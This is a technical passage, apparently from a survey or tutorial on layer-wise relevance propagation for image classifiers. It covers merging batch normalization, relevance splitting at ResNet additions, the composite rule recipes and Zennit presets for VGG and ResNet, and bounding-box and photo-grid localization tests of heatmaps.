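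Merging batch normalization into a neighbouring layer also leaves a full LRP-0 map unchanged, provided the software counts the biases, because it does not alter the gradient. Merging therefore cannot solve a problem described by Rao and colleagues, which is that batch normalization centres the values around zero and so makes the signs of the inputs to the next layer close to random. In their view, the biases then hold much of the information about whether a contribution counts for or against a class. They tested this by blurring gradient × input maps for grids of photographs. Blurring placed more of the positive relevance on the correct photograph for VGG-19 without batch normalization, but brought no systematic improvement for VGG-19 with it or for ResNet.

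### Merging into the preceding or the following layer

Hui and Binder (2019), in *BatchNorm Decomposition for Deep Neural Network Interpretation*, treated batch normalization as a separate problem for LRP. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, instead removed the layer by merging it with a neighbour. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) describes canonization more generally as restructuring a model into a functionally identical one to which established rules apply. The limits on heatmap values that Binder and colleagues derived also assume that the normalization layers have already been merged into the layers that follow them.

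If normalization comes directly after a convolutional or dense layer, the software merges it backwards. The new weights and bias of neuron j are

w′_ij = (w_j / s_j) · w_ij

b′_j = (w_j / s_j) · (b_j − μ_j) + β_j.

Here w_ij and b_j are the old weights and bias, w_j is the normalization scale, and β_j is its shift. For the example neuron, the new weights are (−4, −2, 2) and the new bias is 2. The contributions are −6, −2 and 7, and with the bias they add up to 1, as before.

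If normalization comes directly before the layer, the software merges it forwards. Each input i now has its own scale and shift:

w′_ij = w_ij · w_i / s_i

b′_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ij (β_i − w_i μ_i / s_i).

Forward merging changes the relevance more, because it multiplies the weights of different inputs by different factors, which do not cancel. It also helps when the normalization follows a ReLU, because the merged layer receives the ReLU's outputs, which are never negative, instead of centred values of both signs. The z-plus rule can then sort contributions by the sign of the weight again.

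Forward merging has a complication at the edges of an image, as Pahde and colleagues illustrate. Many convolutions pad their input with zeros so that the filter can also cover the border. The original network adds these zeros after normalization, but the merged network adds them before it.

Suppose that normalization subtracts 2 from every value and the filter then adds up three neighbouring values. A row of fives becomes a row of threes, and at the border, with zero padding, the filter computes 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The merged filter has a bias of −6, so it computes 0 + 5 + 5 − 6 = 4 there instead of 6. Padding with 2 instead of 0 corrects this, because normalization turns 2 into 0. So does a bias that varies with position and counts only the filter positions inside the image, which makes it −4 at the border. Both solutions give the same outputs but distribute relevance differently. With padding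 of 2, z-plus sends a sixth of the border neuron's relevance to a position outside the image.

Zennit keeps such changes only while it computes the heatmap, and warns users not to save the model during that time. One of its tools looks for neighbouring layers automatically, and another lets the user name the pairs to merge. Comparing the network's outputs before and after the change is an easy way to catch an error like the one at the border.

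Local renormalization, used in older networks, cannot be merged into fixed weights. It divides each activation by a quantity that depends on the squares of its neighbours, so the divisor changes with the image. Binder et al. (2016) handled such layers with a Taylor expansion. They gave each input an equal share of the function's value at a reference point, plus the function's slope for that input times the input's distance from that point.

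### Heatmaps with merged and bypassed normalization

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with the older practice of passing relevance through normalization unchanged. They used the box rule at the pixels and z-plus elsewhere, and judged the heatmaps by eye. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, merging made only a slight difference, leaving a little less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On a network with seven convolutional layers, which classified small colour photographs with 94% accuracy, merging made the object stand out more clearly. The improvement was small when the background was plain and very different in colour from the object, and larger when the colours were similar or the background was varied.

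Both maps in each comparison came from the same trained network, so only the treatment of normalization could cause the difference between them. But Guillemot and colleagues expected a good heatmap to mark the outlines and shapes that a person would notice. If the network relied on the background instead, the better explanation would have looked worse by that standard.

They also found that LRP assigned relevance to whole strokes in a digit network trained without batch normalization, but only to the edges in one trained with it. Because these are two different networks, they may well use different features.

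Guillemot and colleagues got unusable maps from dense networks with batch normalization. Relevance covered the centre of the image for every digit, whether they merged the normalization or bypassed it, and whether it came before or after the dense layer. The networks classified 97% to 98% of digits correctly, so poor accuracy was not the cause. Guillemot and colleagues suspect the cause is the dataset, in which the digits always occupy the same place.

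### The thresholded ReLU in DenseNet

In DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block and usually applies normalization, then ReLU, then convolution. Each output therefore goes to several normalization layers with different scales and shifts, so the software cannot merge them all into the convolution that produced it. It also cannot merge a normalization layer into the convolution that follows, because the ReLU lies between them.

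Pahde and colleagues solve this by exchanging the order of normalization and ReLU. The ordinary ReLU switches on where the normalized value crosses zero. In terms of the value before normalization, this happens at

z = μ − b s / w.

A thresholded ReLU replaces every value below z with z if the scale w is positive, and every value above z with z if w is negative. (For negative w, the paper's printed formula compares the value with −z, but the algebra requires z.) Normalization can now follow this step, where it maps z to exactly zero. This places normalization next to the convolution, so the two can be merged.

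For example, let μ = 4, s = 1, w = 2 and b = 2, so z is 3. Normalization turns an input of 5 into 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. It turns an input of 1 into −4, which the ReLU sets to 0. In the new order, the thresholded ReLU comes first, keeping the 5 and raising the 1 to 3. Normalization then gives 4 and 0, as before.

The new form computes the same function, but inactive channels are no longer zero. Suppose a convolution multiplies each of these two channels by 0.5 and adds the results. In the original order, the contributions are 2 and 0, so z-plus gives all the relevance to the first channel. After the rewrite, the contributions are 5 and 3, with a bias of −6. If the software ignores the bias, z-plus gives 37.5% of the relevance to the inactive channel. LRP software usually passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, so this share continues down to the pixels. Canonization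 can thus create a new problem, and whether it helps DenseNet has to be tested experimentally.

### Dividing relevance at a residual addition

Each block of a residual network (ResNet) adds the output of a few convolutions to the signal from a skip connection, or shortcut, around them. Most shortcuts leave the signal unchanged, but where the layer size changes, the shortcut contains a small convolution.

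The addition in a residual block is a linear layer with both weights equal to 1, so the ordinary rules apply to it. Suppose that at some position the shortcut supplies 3 and the convolutions supply −2. The sum is 1, and suppose it has one unit of relevance.

| Treatment of the addition | Shortcut | Convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 |
| z-plus | 1 | 0 |
| equal split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
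| split by absolute value | 0.6 | 0.4 |

At a residual addition, the ordinary gradient copies the relevance to both branches, which doubles the total. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so even if all other layers conserved relevance, the total would grow by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536. This can happen in software that attaches rules to named layers, because programmers often write the addition as a plain plus sign instead of a layer. Zennit therefore makes the addition an explicit layer and divides relevance between the branches in proportion to their signed values, as LRP-0 does. This conserves relevance, but it can produce large shares of opposite sign when the branches nearly cancel.

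Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, proposed splitting the relevance by absolute value, which keeps both shares between 0 and 1. The drawback is that the convolutions in the table receive 40% of the relevance as positive evidence even though they lowered the sum.

They tested variants of their method on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their main score is the area under the insertion curve of class probabilities minus the area under the deletion curve. Deletion is their name for pixel flipping, and insertion is the reverse test, which reveals the most relevant pixels first on a blank image. Splitting relevance by absolute value in all blocks scored 0.545, compared with 0.517 for splitting it equally and 0.510 for sending all of it through the convolutions wherever the shortcut left the signal unchanged.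 The advantage of using the shortcuts is to be expected, since they carry much of the signal.

These differences are small compared with the effect of a later step, in which Otsuki and colleagues round the finished heatmap to a few levels ("heat quantization"). Without rounding, the variant that scored 0.510 scored only 0.376, about the same as the 0.371 of Grad-CAM, a popular method that explains only the last convolutional layer. Rounding adds no information about the network, but it gives many pixels the same score, so part of the gain may come from the order in which the test inserts or removes tied pixels.

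The experiment is also a weak guide to the choice between rules. Otsuki and colleagues used z-plus in every layer they treated as linear, including the dense layer at the top. Sixt and colleagues found that this arrangement produces nearly the same map for every class, a failure that insertion and deletion tests cannot detect on a photograph of a single object. The method also passes relevance through batch normalization unchanged, so it credits the wrong inputs in channels with a negative scale. Otsuki and colleagues verified conservation on 100 images, where the total relevance at three depths matched the starting class probability. This result follows from the formulas, so it confirms only that the code is correct.

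Pahde and colleagues attribute another artefact, a checkerboard pattern in ResNet-50 heatmaps, to shortcuts that change the layer size. These shortcuts often use a 1×1 convolution with stride 2, so three quarters of the input positions never enter the shortcut and receive no relevance through it. Splitting relevance at the addition or merging the normalization layers does not remove the cause, because the shortcut still skips those positions.

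### Pooling and gates

Max pooling needs no special rule in Zennit, because the ordinary gradient already assigns all the relevance to the largest input. The result again depends on how the network computes the maximum. Given inputs of 1.1 and 1, a max-pooling layer assigns its whole output of 1.1 to the first input. The small ReLU network that Montavon and colleagues used to compute the same maximum assigns 0.6 to the first input and 0.5 to the second under the z-plus rule.

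Average pooling is a linear layer with equal weights, so LRP-0 divides its relevance in proportion to the activations. If four positions hold the values 6, 2, 0 and 0, their shares are 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. The ordinary gradient would give each position 25%. This difference matters most at the end of a ResNet, where the network averages each channel over the whole image. On a 7 by 7 grid, the gradient would give each position 1/49 of a channel's relevance and erase the information about where the channel was active.

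EfficientNet also contains squeeze-and-excitation blocks. Each block averages every channel over all positions and passes the averages through two small layers, the second of which ends in a sigmoid. This produces a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the block multiplies the whole channel by its gate. For example, a gate of 0.5 turns a signal of 4 into 2.

Multiplication is not a weighted sum, so the basic formula does not determine how to divide the relevance of 2. Gradient × input would assign 2 to the signal and 2 to the gate, which doubles the total. Pahde and colleagues use the "signal-takes-it-all" rule, also used for LSTMs, which gives the signal all the relevance and the gate none.

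This conserves relevance and avoids the sigmoid, but the heatmap cannot show why a gate was open. The gate depends on averages over the whole image, so a patch of sky could open the gate for a channel that responds to wings, and all of the channel's relevance would still go to the wing.

### Scores before and after canonization

Pahde and colleagues measured the effect of canonization on VGG-16, ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121, using photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They explained each network with z-plus in every layer and with two composites, one of which uses alpha 2, beta 1. They then calculated six scores from their five classes of measures. Canonization leaves the predictions unchanged, so any real difference between the scores with and without it comes from the explanation. They also searched for the best rule settings in the same paper.

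DenseNet-121 gained the most in faithfulness, with scores rising from 0.15–0.26, depending on the rules, to 0.31–0.33. The thresholded ReLU can give relevance to inactive channels, but on this measure the benefits of the rewrite clearly outweighed that drawback. The scores for the three rule settings also moved closer together, which suggests that the untreated normalization layers had caused much of the earlier difference.

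Canonization changed little on VGG-16, whose layers form a simple chain without shortcuts or gates. On EfficientNet-B0 with the alpha 2, beta 1 composite, it lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20. EfficientNet-B0 has gates. It also does not use ReLUs, which weakens the usual argument for sorting contributions by sign. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether either feature caused the decline, but they show that an equivalent network with simpler layers does not always yield a more faithful heatmap.

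The comparison tests canonization as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of merging normalization from that of other changes to the same network. The size of a gain also depends on the software used, because a heatmap is easier to improve if the software leaves the ordinary gradient in normalization layers than if it passes relevance through them. The test used only one canonical form of each network, although many other equivalent forms exist. A higher score is a reason to prefer one of two ways of writing the function, but it does not show that the relevance in the better map is correct. Tasks with known answers, such as CLEVR-XAI, come closer to testing that.

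The random-logit scores show a problem that depends on the rules instead. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class are identical. On VGG-16, z-plus in every layer scored about 1.0, while the composites scored between 0.54 and 0.66. Merging layers is unlikely to fix this, because z-plus still never assigns negative shares in a merged layer.

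## Recommended combinations of rules and the heatmaps that led to them

Once a network is in a form that suits the rules, the user must choose a rule for each layer. For several years, the main evidence for these choices was how the heatmaps looked. Two descriptions from 2019 summarize the resulting advice for image classifiers, and the presets in current software largely follow them.

### From one rule to several

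The 2015 paper that introduced LRP used a single rule in all layers, as did other early applications. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain why this often gave poor results. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule worked well in shallow networks but produced overly complex heatmaps in deeper ones. The alpha-beta rule produced clean, visually pleasing heatmaps, but it consistently gave relevance to features unrelated to the object. Using signed rules near the output and a noise-suppressing rule closer to the input seemed likely to combine the advantages of both.

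Researchers adopted such combinations gradually, sometimes for practical reasons. The 2017 comparison of age and gender classifiers used the flat rule in some lower layers to equalize resolution, and other researchers used it to make heatmaps easier for people to read. In 2019, Kohlbrenner and colleagues cited five publications that assigned rules by layer type and position. These publications supported the practice only with the observations of human viewers, who saw less noise from gradient shattering and clearer differences between heatmaps for different classes.

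### The 2019 recipe for VGG-16

Montavon's tutorial implements the advice of a 2019 overview chapter, which he wrote with four colleagues, for VGG-16. This network has 13 convolutional layers in five groups, each followed by a max-pooling layer, and three dense layers at the top. The table lists the rules from the output layer down. The reasons for them come from a later chapter by Samek and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the overview.

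| Layers | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| three dense layers | LRP-0 | the function from here to the logit is simple, so following the gradient closely adds little noise |
| upper six convolutional layers | epsilon, with ε = 0.25 × the root mean square of the layer's sums | neurons with weak or contradictory inputs lose relevance, which leaves a sparser explanation |
| next six convolutional layers | gamma, with γ = 0.25 | the effect of a single pixel is hard to determine, so relevance should go to groups of pixels |
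| first convolutional layer | box | pixel values can be negative, unlike the outputs of a ReLU |

Samek and colleagues also extend their Taylor argument, which favours reference points close to the input, to the gamma rule. For the example neuron, with inputs (1.5, 1, 3.5), LRP-0 uses the origin as its reference point, 3.9 units from the input. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.5 halves this distance. The gamma rule searches along a line on which inputs with positive weights shrink faster than the others. With γ = 0.25, the neuron's sum reaches zero at (0.88, 0.58, 2.33), 1.4 units from the input, and with γ = 1 the distance falls to 0.6. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to the Taylor justification applies here too.

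As part of the recipe, Montavon's code also treats each max-pooling layer as an average-pooling layer in the backward pass. Every active position in a pooling window then receives a share of the relevance, so the relevance no longer jumps to another position when a different activation becomes the largest. However, some relevance goes to activations that max pooling discarded in the forward pass.

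Montavon applies the recipe to a photograph for which "castle" has the highest logit, 11.0, followed by "church" with 9.5. The heatmap marks the outline of the castle as evidence for the class and gives negative relevance to a traffic sign and to a roof on the left. This looks sensible, especially since the network also gives "street sign" a fairly high logit of 7.1. The tutorial does not test the negative relevance, which could be done simply by covering the sign and checking whether the score for "castle" rises.

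The layer numbers in the code fit only VGG-16, so anyone who adapts it to another network has to check them. In VGG-11 with batch normalization, the same numbers would extend the gamma rule into the fourth group of convolutional layers and apply the large ε to the first dense layer. The text of the tutorial's digit example describes four rules, but the network has only three layers of weights. The code applies the box rule to the first layer, the gamma rule to the second and the epsilon rule to the third, so it never applies LRP-0.

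### Epsilon, alpha-beta and flat

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a simpler pattern as the current best practice:

- In the dense layers near the output, use the epsilon rule with an ε far below 1, or LRP-0.
- In the convolutional layers, use the alpha-beta rule, usually with α = 1 or α = 2.
- In the layers nearest the input, use the flat rule. Most users apply it only to the first layer, and some use the box rule there instead.

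They argue that the alpha-beta rule suits convolutional filters because each filter responds to a local feature and has ReLUs before and after it. The rule also assumes positive activations, but output logits can be negative, which is another reason not to use it in the top layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, like Gibaru and Nyiri, write the condition on α and β as α + β = 1.

Unlike the VGG-16 recipe, this pattern does not treat the upper convolutional layers separately, and no layer has a large ε. The two agree on the dense layers but handle the next six layers of VGG-16 differently. In those six layers, Montavon's recipe keeps the balance between positive and negative contributions and filters out weakly active neurons, whereas the alpha-beta rule changes the balance immediately below the dense layers.

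The composite needs only one backward pass. Kohlbrenner and colleagues consider this an advantage over other ways of making heatmaps depend on the class, some of which need several passes or cannot assign negative relevance.

### The cat and the dog

To show what the composite changes, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, each of which has its own class in VGG-16. With each of seven methods, they computed one heatmap for the dog's logit and another for the cat's.

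Four of the methods treat all layers alike: LRP-0, the alpha-beta rule, and two related techniques, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution. Their heatmaps highlighted the same areas whichever animal the researchers asked about. The other three methods were composites, whose heatmaps did depend on the animal. They used the flat rule in the first layer only, in the first three convolutional layers, or in the whole convolutional stack. As the flat rule covered more layers, the heatmap changed from fine local features to a very coarse region.

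VGG-16 learned from images with only one label each. Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that the network still learned that a dog is not a cat, and that the composites make this visible.

The coarsest composite suggests that the difference between the classes comes from the dense layers. It applies the flat rule, which ignores weights and activations, to the whole convolutional stack, so only the dense layers can separate the cat from the dog. They distribute relevance over a grid of 7 by 7 positions, spaced 32 pixels apart in the image, which is fine enough to separate two animals in different parts of a photograph. The comparison therefore supports using a signed rule in the dense layers. It is much weaker evidence that the alpha-beta rule below them adds class-specific detail, and Sixt and colleagues found little such detail when they tested a similar composite on VGG-16.

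The single-rule heatmaps for different classes look similar for more than one reason. With the alpha-beta rule, the heatmaps are almost the same, as Gibaru and Nyiri showed using rank correlations. LRP-0 heatmaps do depend on the class, but their noise makes the differences hard to see.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that the composite heatmaps match an "intuitive expectation" more closely. They did not treat this as sufficient evidence, so they also measured localization on two large collections of photographs.

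### Presets in software

Several libraries implement these rules. In Zennit, which works with the neural network library PyTorch, presets take their names from the rules they contain, listed in order from output to input. The documentation for version 1.0.0 describes five LRP presets, which the table compares with the VGG-16 recipe.

| Combination | Dense layers | Convolutional layers after the first | First layer |
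|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 recipe | LRP-0 | epsilon in the upper six, gamma in the lower six | box |
| EpsilonGammaBox | epsilon | gamma | box |
| EpsilonPlus | epsilon | z-plus | z-plus |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | epsilon | z-plus | flat |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | epsilon | alpha 2, beta 1 | alpha 2, beta 1 |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | epsilon | alpha 2, beta 1 | flat |

The two presets whose names end in "Flat" match the pattern of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Researchers also use the presets as standard comparisons. In the supplement to the canonization study, Pahde (2023) lists the combinations in EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 as composites suggested in the literature.

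The Zennit 0.5.1 documentation gives EpsilonGammaBox default values of 0.000001 for ε and 0.25 for γ. A separate stabilizer setting, also 0.000001 by default, keeps the denominators of the other rules from being zero. The user must supply the limits for the box rule.

Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, which documents an LRP package for the programming language Julia, gives the same defaults for ε and γ. It describes the epsilon rule as common in middle layers and the gamma rule as common in lower ones. ExplainabilityMethods, an older Julia package, has the same two defaults and advice, and adds LRP-0 for upper layers and the box rule for pixels.

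The presets assume a network that starts with convolutions. EpsilonGammaBox applies the box rule to the first convolutional layer, so in a network with only dense layers it uses the epsilon rule throughout. With the default ε and ReLUs, the result is almost the same as gradient × input. EpsilonPlusFlat applies the flat rule to the first layer even if that layer is dense, which erases all information about position.

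### Where the recommendations disagree

The EpsilonGammaBox preset is easy to mistake for the VGG-16 recipe because the two contain nearly the same rules. But the preset uses the epsilon rule only in the dense layers, where the default ε is so small that the rule behaves like LRP-0. In the upper six convolutional layers it uses the gamma rule, so it never filters out weakly active neurons. At the example neuron, the gamma rule passes on the full unit of relevance, while the epsilon rule with ε = 0.5 passes on only half.

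Users of the Julia packages can also lose the filtering by keeping the default ε. The advice to use the epsilon rule in middle layers agrees with Montavon's recipe, but the default is too small to filter out weakly active neurons and in practice only prevents division by zero. In a layer whose typical sum is 2, Montavon's formula gives an ε of 0.5, which is 500,000 times the default. With the default, the epsilon rule is therefore effectively LRP-0 in the middle layers.

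Zennit's tutorial on VGG and ResNet also has a version of EpsilonGammaBox that sets ε to 0.1 times the typical size of a layer's values. This restores the filtering, but in the dense layers, where Montavon avoids it.

The sources also disagree on how to handle pooling. Montavon spreads relevance over the whole pooling window, whereas Samek and colleagues describe giving all of it to the largest activation, which is Zennit's default. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, so Montavon's heatmap can be smoother than Zennit's even when both use the same propagation rules.

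Samek and colleagues also give advice that seems to conflict with using composites. For an unfamiliar network with ReLUs, they suggest first trying z-plus in every hidden layer, because it has no settings to choose and returns only positive relevance. In the same chapter, they note that z-plus tends not to be selective enough on ordinary image classifiers. Using z-plus in every layer gives nearly the same heatmap for every class, so it can show which parts of the image activate the network but is a poor choice for explaining why the network predicted one class rather than another. If an objective measure of quality is available for the task, they recommend using it to compare combinations of rules and settings. Later searches of this kind did not always support the standard composites.

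### Choosing a preset for a VGG network

The following procedure uses Zennit and a VGG network trained on ImageNet.

1. Load the trained weights, switch the network to evaluation mode, and check that it predicts a sensible class.
2. If the network contains batch normalization, add the VGG canonizer, which merges it into the convolutions.
3. Choose EpsilonPlusFlat to find the relevant region. Choose EpsilonGammaBox to see finer structure and negative evidence, and compute the pixel limits with the same normalization as the image.
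4. Make a heatmap for the predicted class and another for a competing class.
5. Add up the relevance of the three colour values at each pixel, and use a colour scale with zero in the middle.

The choice of competing class matters in step 4. For Montavon's photograph, "street sign" would be an easy comparison because the sign and the castle are in different places. "Church" would be harder because much of the evidence for both classes probably lies in the same building. A composite that separates the castle from the street sign may still fail to show what makes the building a castle rather than a church.

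Zennit's examples start the backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class, while Montavon starts with the logit. This changes only the scale of the heatmap if the logit is positive, but also reverses the colours if it is negative. Suppose a class has a logit of −2 and one input to its neuron contributes +1. Starting from 1, the epsilon rule gives that input a relevance of about −0.5, although it supports the class. Multiplying the heatmap by the logit restores the correct sign. This can matter for a competing class, whose logit may well be negative.

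If the EpsilonGammaBox map is still too noisy, the user can try Montavon's treatment of the upper convolutional layers. Zennit presets assign rules by layer type, so the user has to list the layers by name to treat the upper convolutional layers differently from the lower ones. In PyTorch's version of VGG-16, convolutions 2 to 14 receive the gamma rule, and convolutions 17 to 28 receive the epsilon rule with a scaled ε. Reproducing the full recipe also requires replacing max pooling with average pooling in the backward pass.

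Simpler changes do not require a full list. Zennit places the user's own entries before the preset's and applies the first one that matches a layer. For example, adding one entry for dense layers replaces the epsilon rule in all of them.

### Choosing a preset for a ResNet

A ResNet needs the ResNet canonizer, which merges batch normalization and turns each residual addition into a layer with its own rule. Zennit's tutorial then applies both EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonGammaBox to ResNet-18 without recommending one over the other.

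For a ResNet, there is a reason to begin with EpsilonGammaBox. The cat-and-dog comparison worked on VGG-16 because three dense layers separated the classes before the relevance reached the convolutions. A ResNet has only one dense layer, so EpsilonPlusFlat uses z-plus almost everywhere. Sixt and colleagues found that heatmaps from a similar combination converged across the whole image on ResNet-50. They did not test the gamma rule, so comparing the heatmaps for two classes is essential here. If the two look alike, the user can reduce γ or use the epsilon rule in the last few convolutional layers, though this adds noise.

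The tutorial also shows a composite that works without a canonizer. It passes relevance through batch normalization unchanged. The tutorial describes it as treating the two branches of each residual connection equally, but each branch receives all the relevance instead of half, because the software leaves the ordinary gradient in place at the addition. Each of ResNet-18's eight residual blocks therefore doubles the total relevance, which grows by a factor of 256. Every path from the output to the pixels passes through all eight additions, so the factor is the same for every pixel and the heatmap shows the same pattern as an equal split would. However, users can't compare its total with the logit or with another composite's total.

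### What inspection can settle

Fine-grained noise, grid patterns and unsuitable resolution are easy to see in a heatmap. A single photograph can also reveal that the heatmaps do not depend on the class. If those for "cat" and "dog" are the same, neither can explain why the network preferred one to the other. A visible difference is weaker evidence that the method works, since it may come entirely from the dense layers, and one photograph does not show how often the method succeeds.

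The display can also affect the comparison. ExplainabilityMethods can combine a pixel's relevance values for red, green and blue by taking their sum, their norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or their largest absolute value. For values of 2, −1.5 and 0, these give 0.5, 2.5 and 2, so a pixel can look almost irrelevant or highly relevant under the same propagation rules. In one experiment, Samek and colleagues used absolute values and a slight blur when they laid heatmaps over images. Blurring hides some of the noise that viewers use to judge a rule, so a fair comparison needs the same display for every method.

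A heatmap can also look right when the network is untrained. Zennit's tutorial explains the class "lighthouse" for a photograph of a lighthouse, but it uses random weights by default. The networks on the page predict four different classes, none of them "lighthouse". This is fine for demonstrating the software, but the heatmaps don't show how a trained network recognizes lighthouses. The proof by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the outline of a lighthouse in such a heatmap could come from the photograph and the rule alone.

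People can also reject a faithful heatmap because it looks wrong. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning model that recognized horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A faithful heatmap for that model would highlight the tag, but someone who chose rules by how well the heatmap covered the horse would prefer a misleading one.

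## Tests of whether relevance falls on the right object

To go beyond inspecting heatmaps, Kohlbrenner and colleagues used a localization test in 2019 to compare whole composites. In 2023, Rao and colleagues used another localization test to measure the effect of a single setting, the γ of the gamma rule. Both found that using a signed rule near the output, followed by a rule that favours positive contributions, puts more relevance on the right object than using LRP-0 in every layer. It is less clear that the resulting heatmaps are also more faithful to the model.

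### Relevance inside the bounding box

Kohlbrenner and colleagues used two photo datasets with a bounding box, or rectangle, around each labelled object. They took about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC 2007, many of which show several kinds of object, and explained a CaffeNet trained on Pascal VOC 2012. They made one heatmap for each class present in an image, about 15,000 in all. They also took 50,000 images from ImageNet, each with one labelled class, and explained VGG-16. They always explained the correct class, even when the network predicted another.

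Their basic score is the share of all positive relevance that lies inside the box. It depends heavily on the size of the object. If the box covers 80% of the image, a heatmap with the same relevance at every pixel gets 0.8. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore also report a weighted score, which multiplies the share by the area of the image divided by the area of the box, so a uniform heatmap always gets 1. If a box covers 20% of the image and contains 60% of the positive relevance, the weighted score is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which means positive relevance is three times as dense inside the box as in the image as a whole.

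Small objects influence the weighted average most. A box covering 5% of the image can score up to 20, while one covering 80% can score at most 1.25.

The table gives the main results. The composites use LRP-0 or LRP-ε with a tiny ε in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that also discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass.

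| Method | VOC, weighted | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet share, boxes up to 25% of image | ImageNet share, all boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composite, alpha 2, flat first layer | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| composite, alpha 2 | 2.475 | 1.797 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| composite, alpha 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| composite, alpha 1, flat first layer | 2.598 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| alpha 2, beta 1 in every layer | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.332 | 0.706 |
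| z-plus in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Guided Backprop | 1.943 | 1.640 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
| uniform heatmap | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

On VOC, every composite scored higher than any rule used alone. The best composite reached 2.716, compared with 2.128 for LRP-0 and 1.486 for z-plus. On ImageNet, the best composite again scored highest, but LRP-0 scored lower than z-plus (1.347 against 1.609).

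Used alone, the z-plus rule produces a heatmap that hardly depends on the class, so on a VOC image with a person and a horse, it marks both, whichever one the user asks about. This matters less on ImageNet, where each image has only one labelled class. LRP-0 alone distinguishes the classes, but its heatmaps are noisy. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its low ImageNet score to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes gradient shattering worse. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the network and the photographs, so it cannot isolate the effect of depth.

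### How large the advantage is

On ImageNet, the advantage of the composites depends on the size of the objects. Over all boxes, without weighting, Guided Backprop scored 0.710, almost the same as the best composite at 0.714. Alpha 2, beta 1 in every layer scored 0.706, higher than the other three composites. The average ImageNet box covers 55% of the image, which leaves little background where relevance could wrongly fall. For boxes that cover at most a quarter of the image, the best composite scored 0.397, well above Guided Backprop at 0.312.

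Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than fine-tuning its settings. The VOC results support this. Switching from z-plus in every layer to the alpha 1 composite raised the weighted score from 1.486 to 2.664, while the four composites differed by at most 0.24. On ImageNet, however, the same switch added only 0.095, about half the 0.198 gained by changing alpha from 1 to 2 in the composite with a flat first layer.

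With alpha 2, the flat rule raised the score by 0.241 on VOC and 0.105 on ImageNet. With alpha 1, it lowered the VOC score by 0.066 and left the ImageNet score unchanged. A likely reason is that the score excludes negative relevance. With alpha 2, the convolutional layers give neighbouring pixels relevance of opposite signs, which the flat rule spreads over the same patch, so they cancel before the score is computed. With alpha 1, the convolutional layers produce few opposite signs to cancel, so this spreading mainly carries relevance across the edge of the box. This would also explain why the effects were larger on CaffeNet, whose first filters cover 11 by 11 pixels, than on VGG-16, whose filters cover 3 by 3.

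The experiment included neither the gamma rule nor the box rule, and the only ε tested was so small that its results matched LRP-0's. It therefore supports Zennit's EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 presets, with or without the flat rule, but not EpsilonGammaBox or Montavon's recipe for VGG-16. Neither network had skip connections. Other fields still adopted the result as general advice. In 2022, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* described the composite to geoscientists as a suggested "best practice" for deep convolutional networks.

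### Four photographs in a grid

A bounding box excludes the background, which a network may have good reason to use. Rao and colleagues reduce this problem by making a whole photograph the target. They place four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid, pass the grid through the network as one image, and explain each class in turn. The score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of the explained class. A perfect heatmap scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25.

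They built 500 grids, which gave 2,000 heatmaps per method. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, so each photograph probably contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three classes.

The test of γ used VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with batch normalization merged into neighbouring layers. The composite had the same structure as EpsilonGammaBox, with the epsilon rule in the dense layers, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the box rule at the pixels. The test covered γ values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25, as well as z-plus, the limit as γ goes to infinity.

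Values up to 0.01 localized poorly, especially at the pixels. Values of 0.1 and above scored high on both networks. Rao and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, but the change clearly occurs between 0.01 and 0.1. The usual default of 0.25 is therefore large enough. The test gives little reason to prefer it to 0.1 or to z-plus, although the three can produce quite different negative relevance.

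Rao and colleagues also stopped the backward pass early and measured localization at intermediate layers. At the last convolutional layer, gradient × input localized about as well as Grad-CAM. It got steadily worse closer to the pixels, until positive relevance was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. The composite with z-plus scored highly at every depth on all seven convolutional networks they tried. So the layers above the last convolution had already separated the four photographs, and the positive rules preserved this separation through the lower layers, where LRP-0 lost it.

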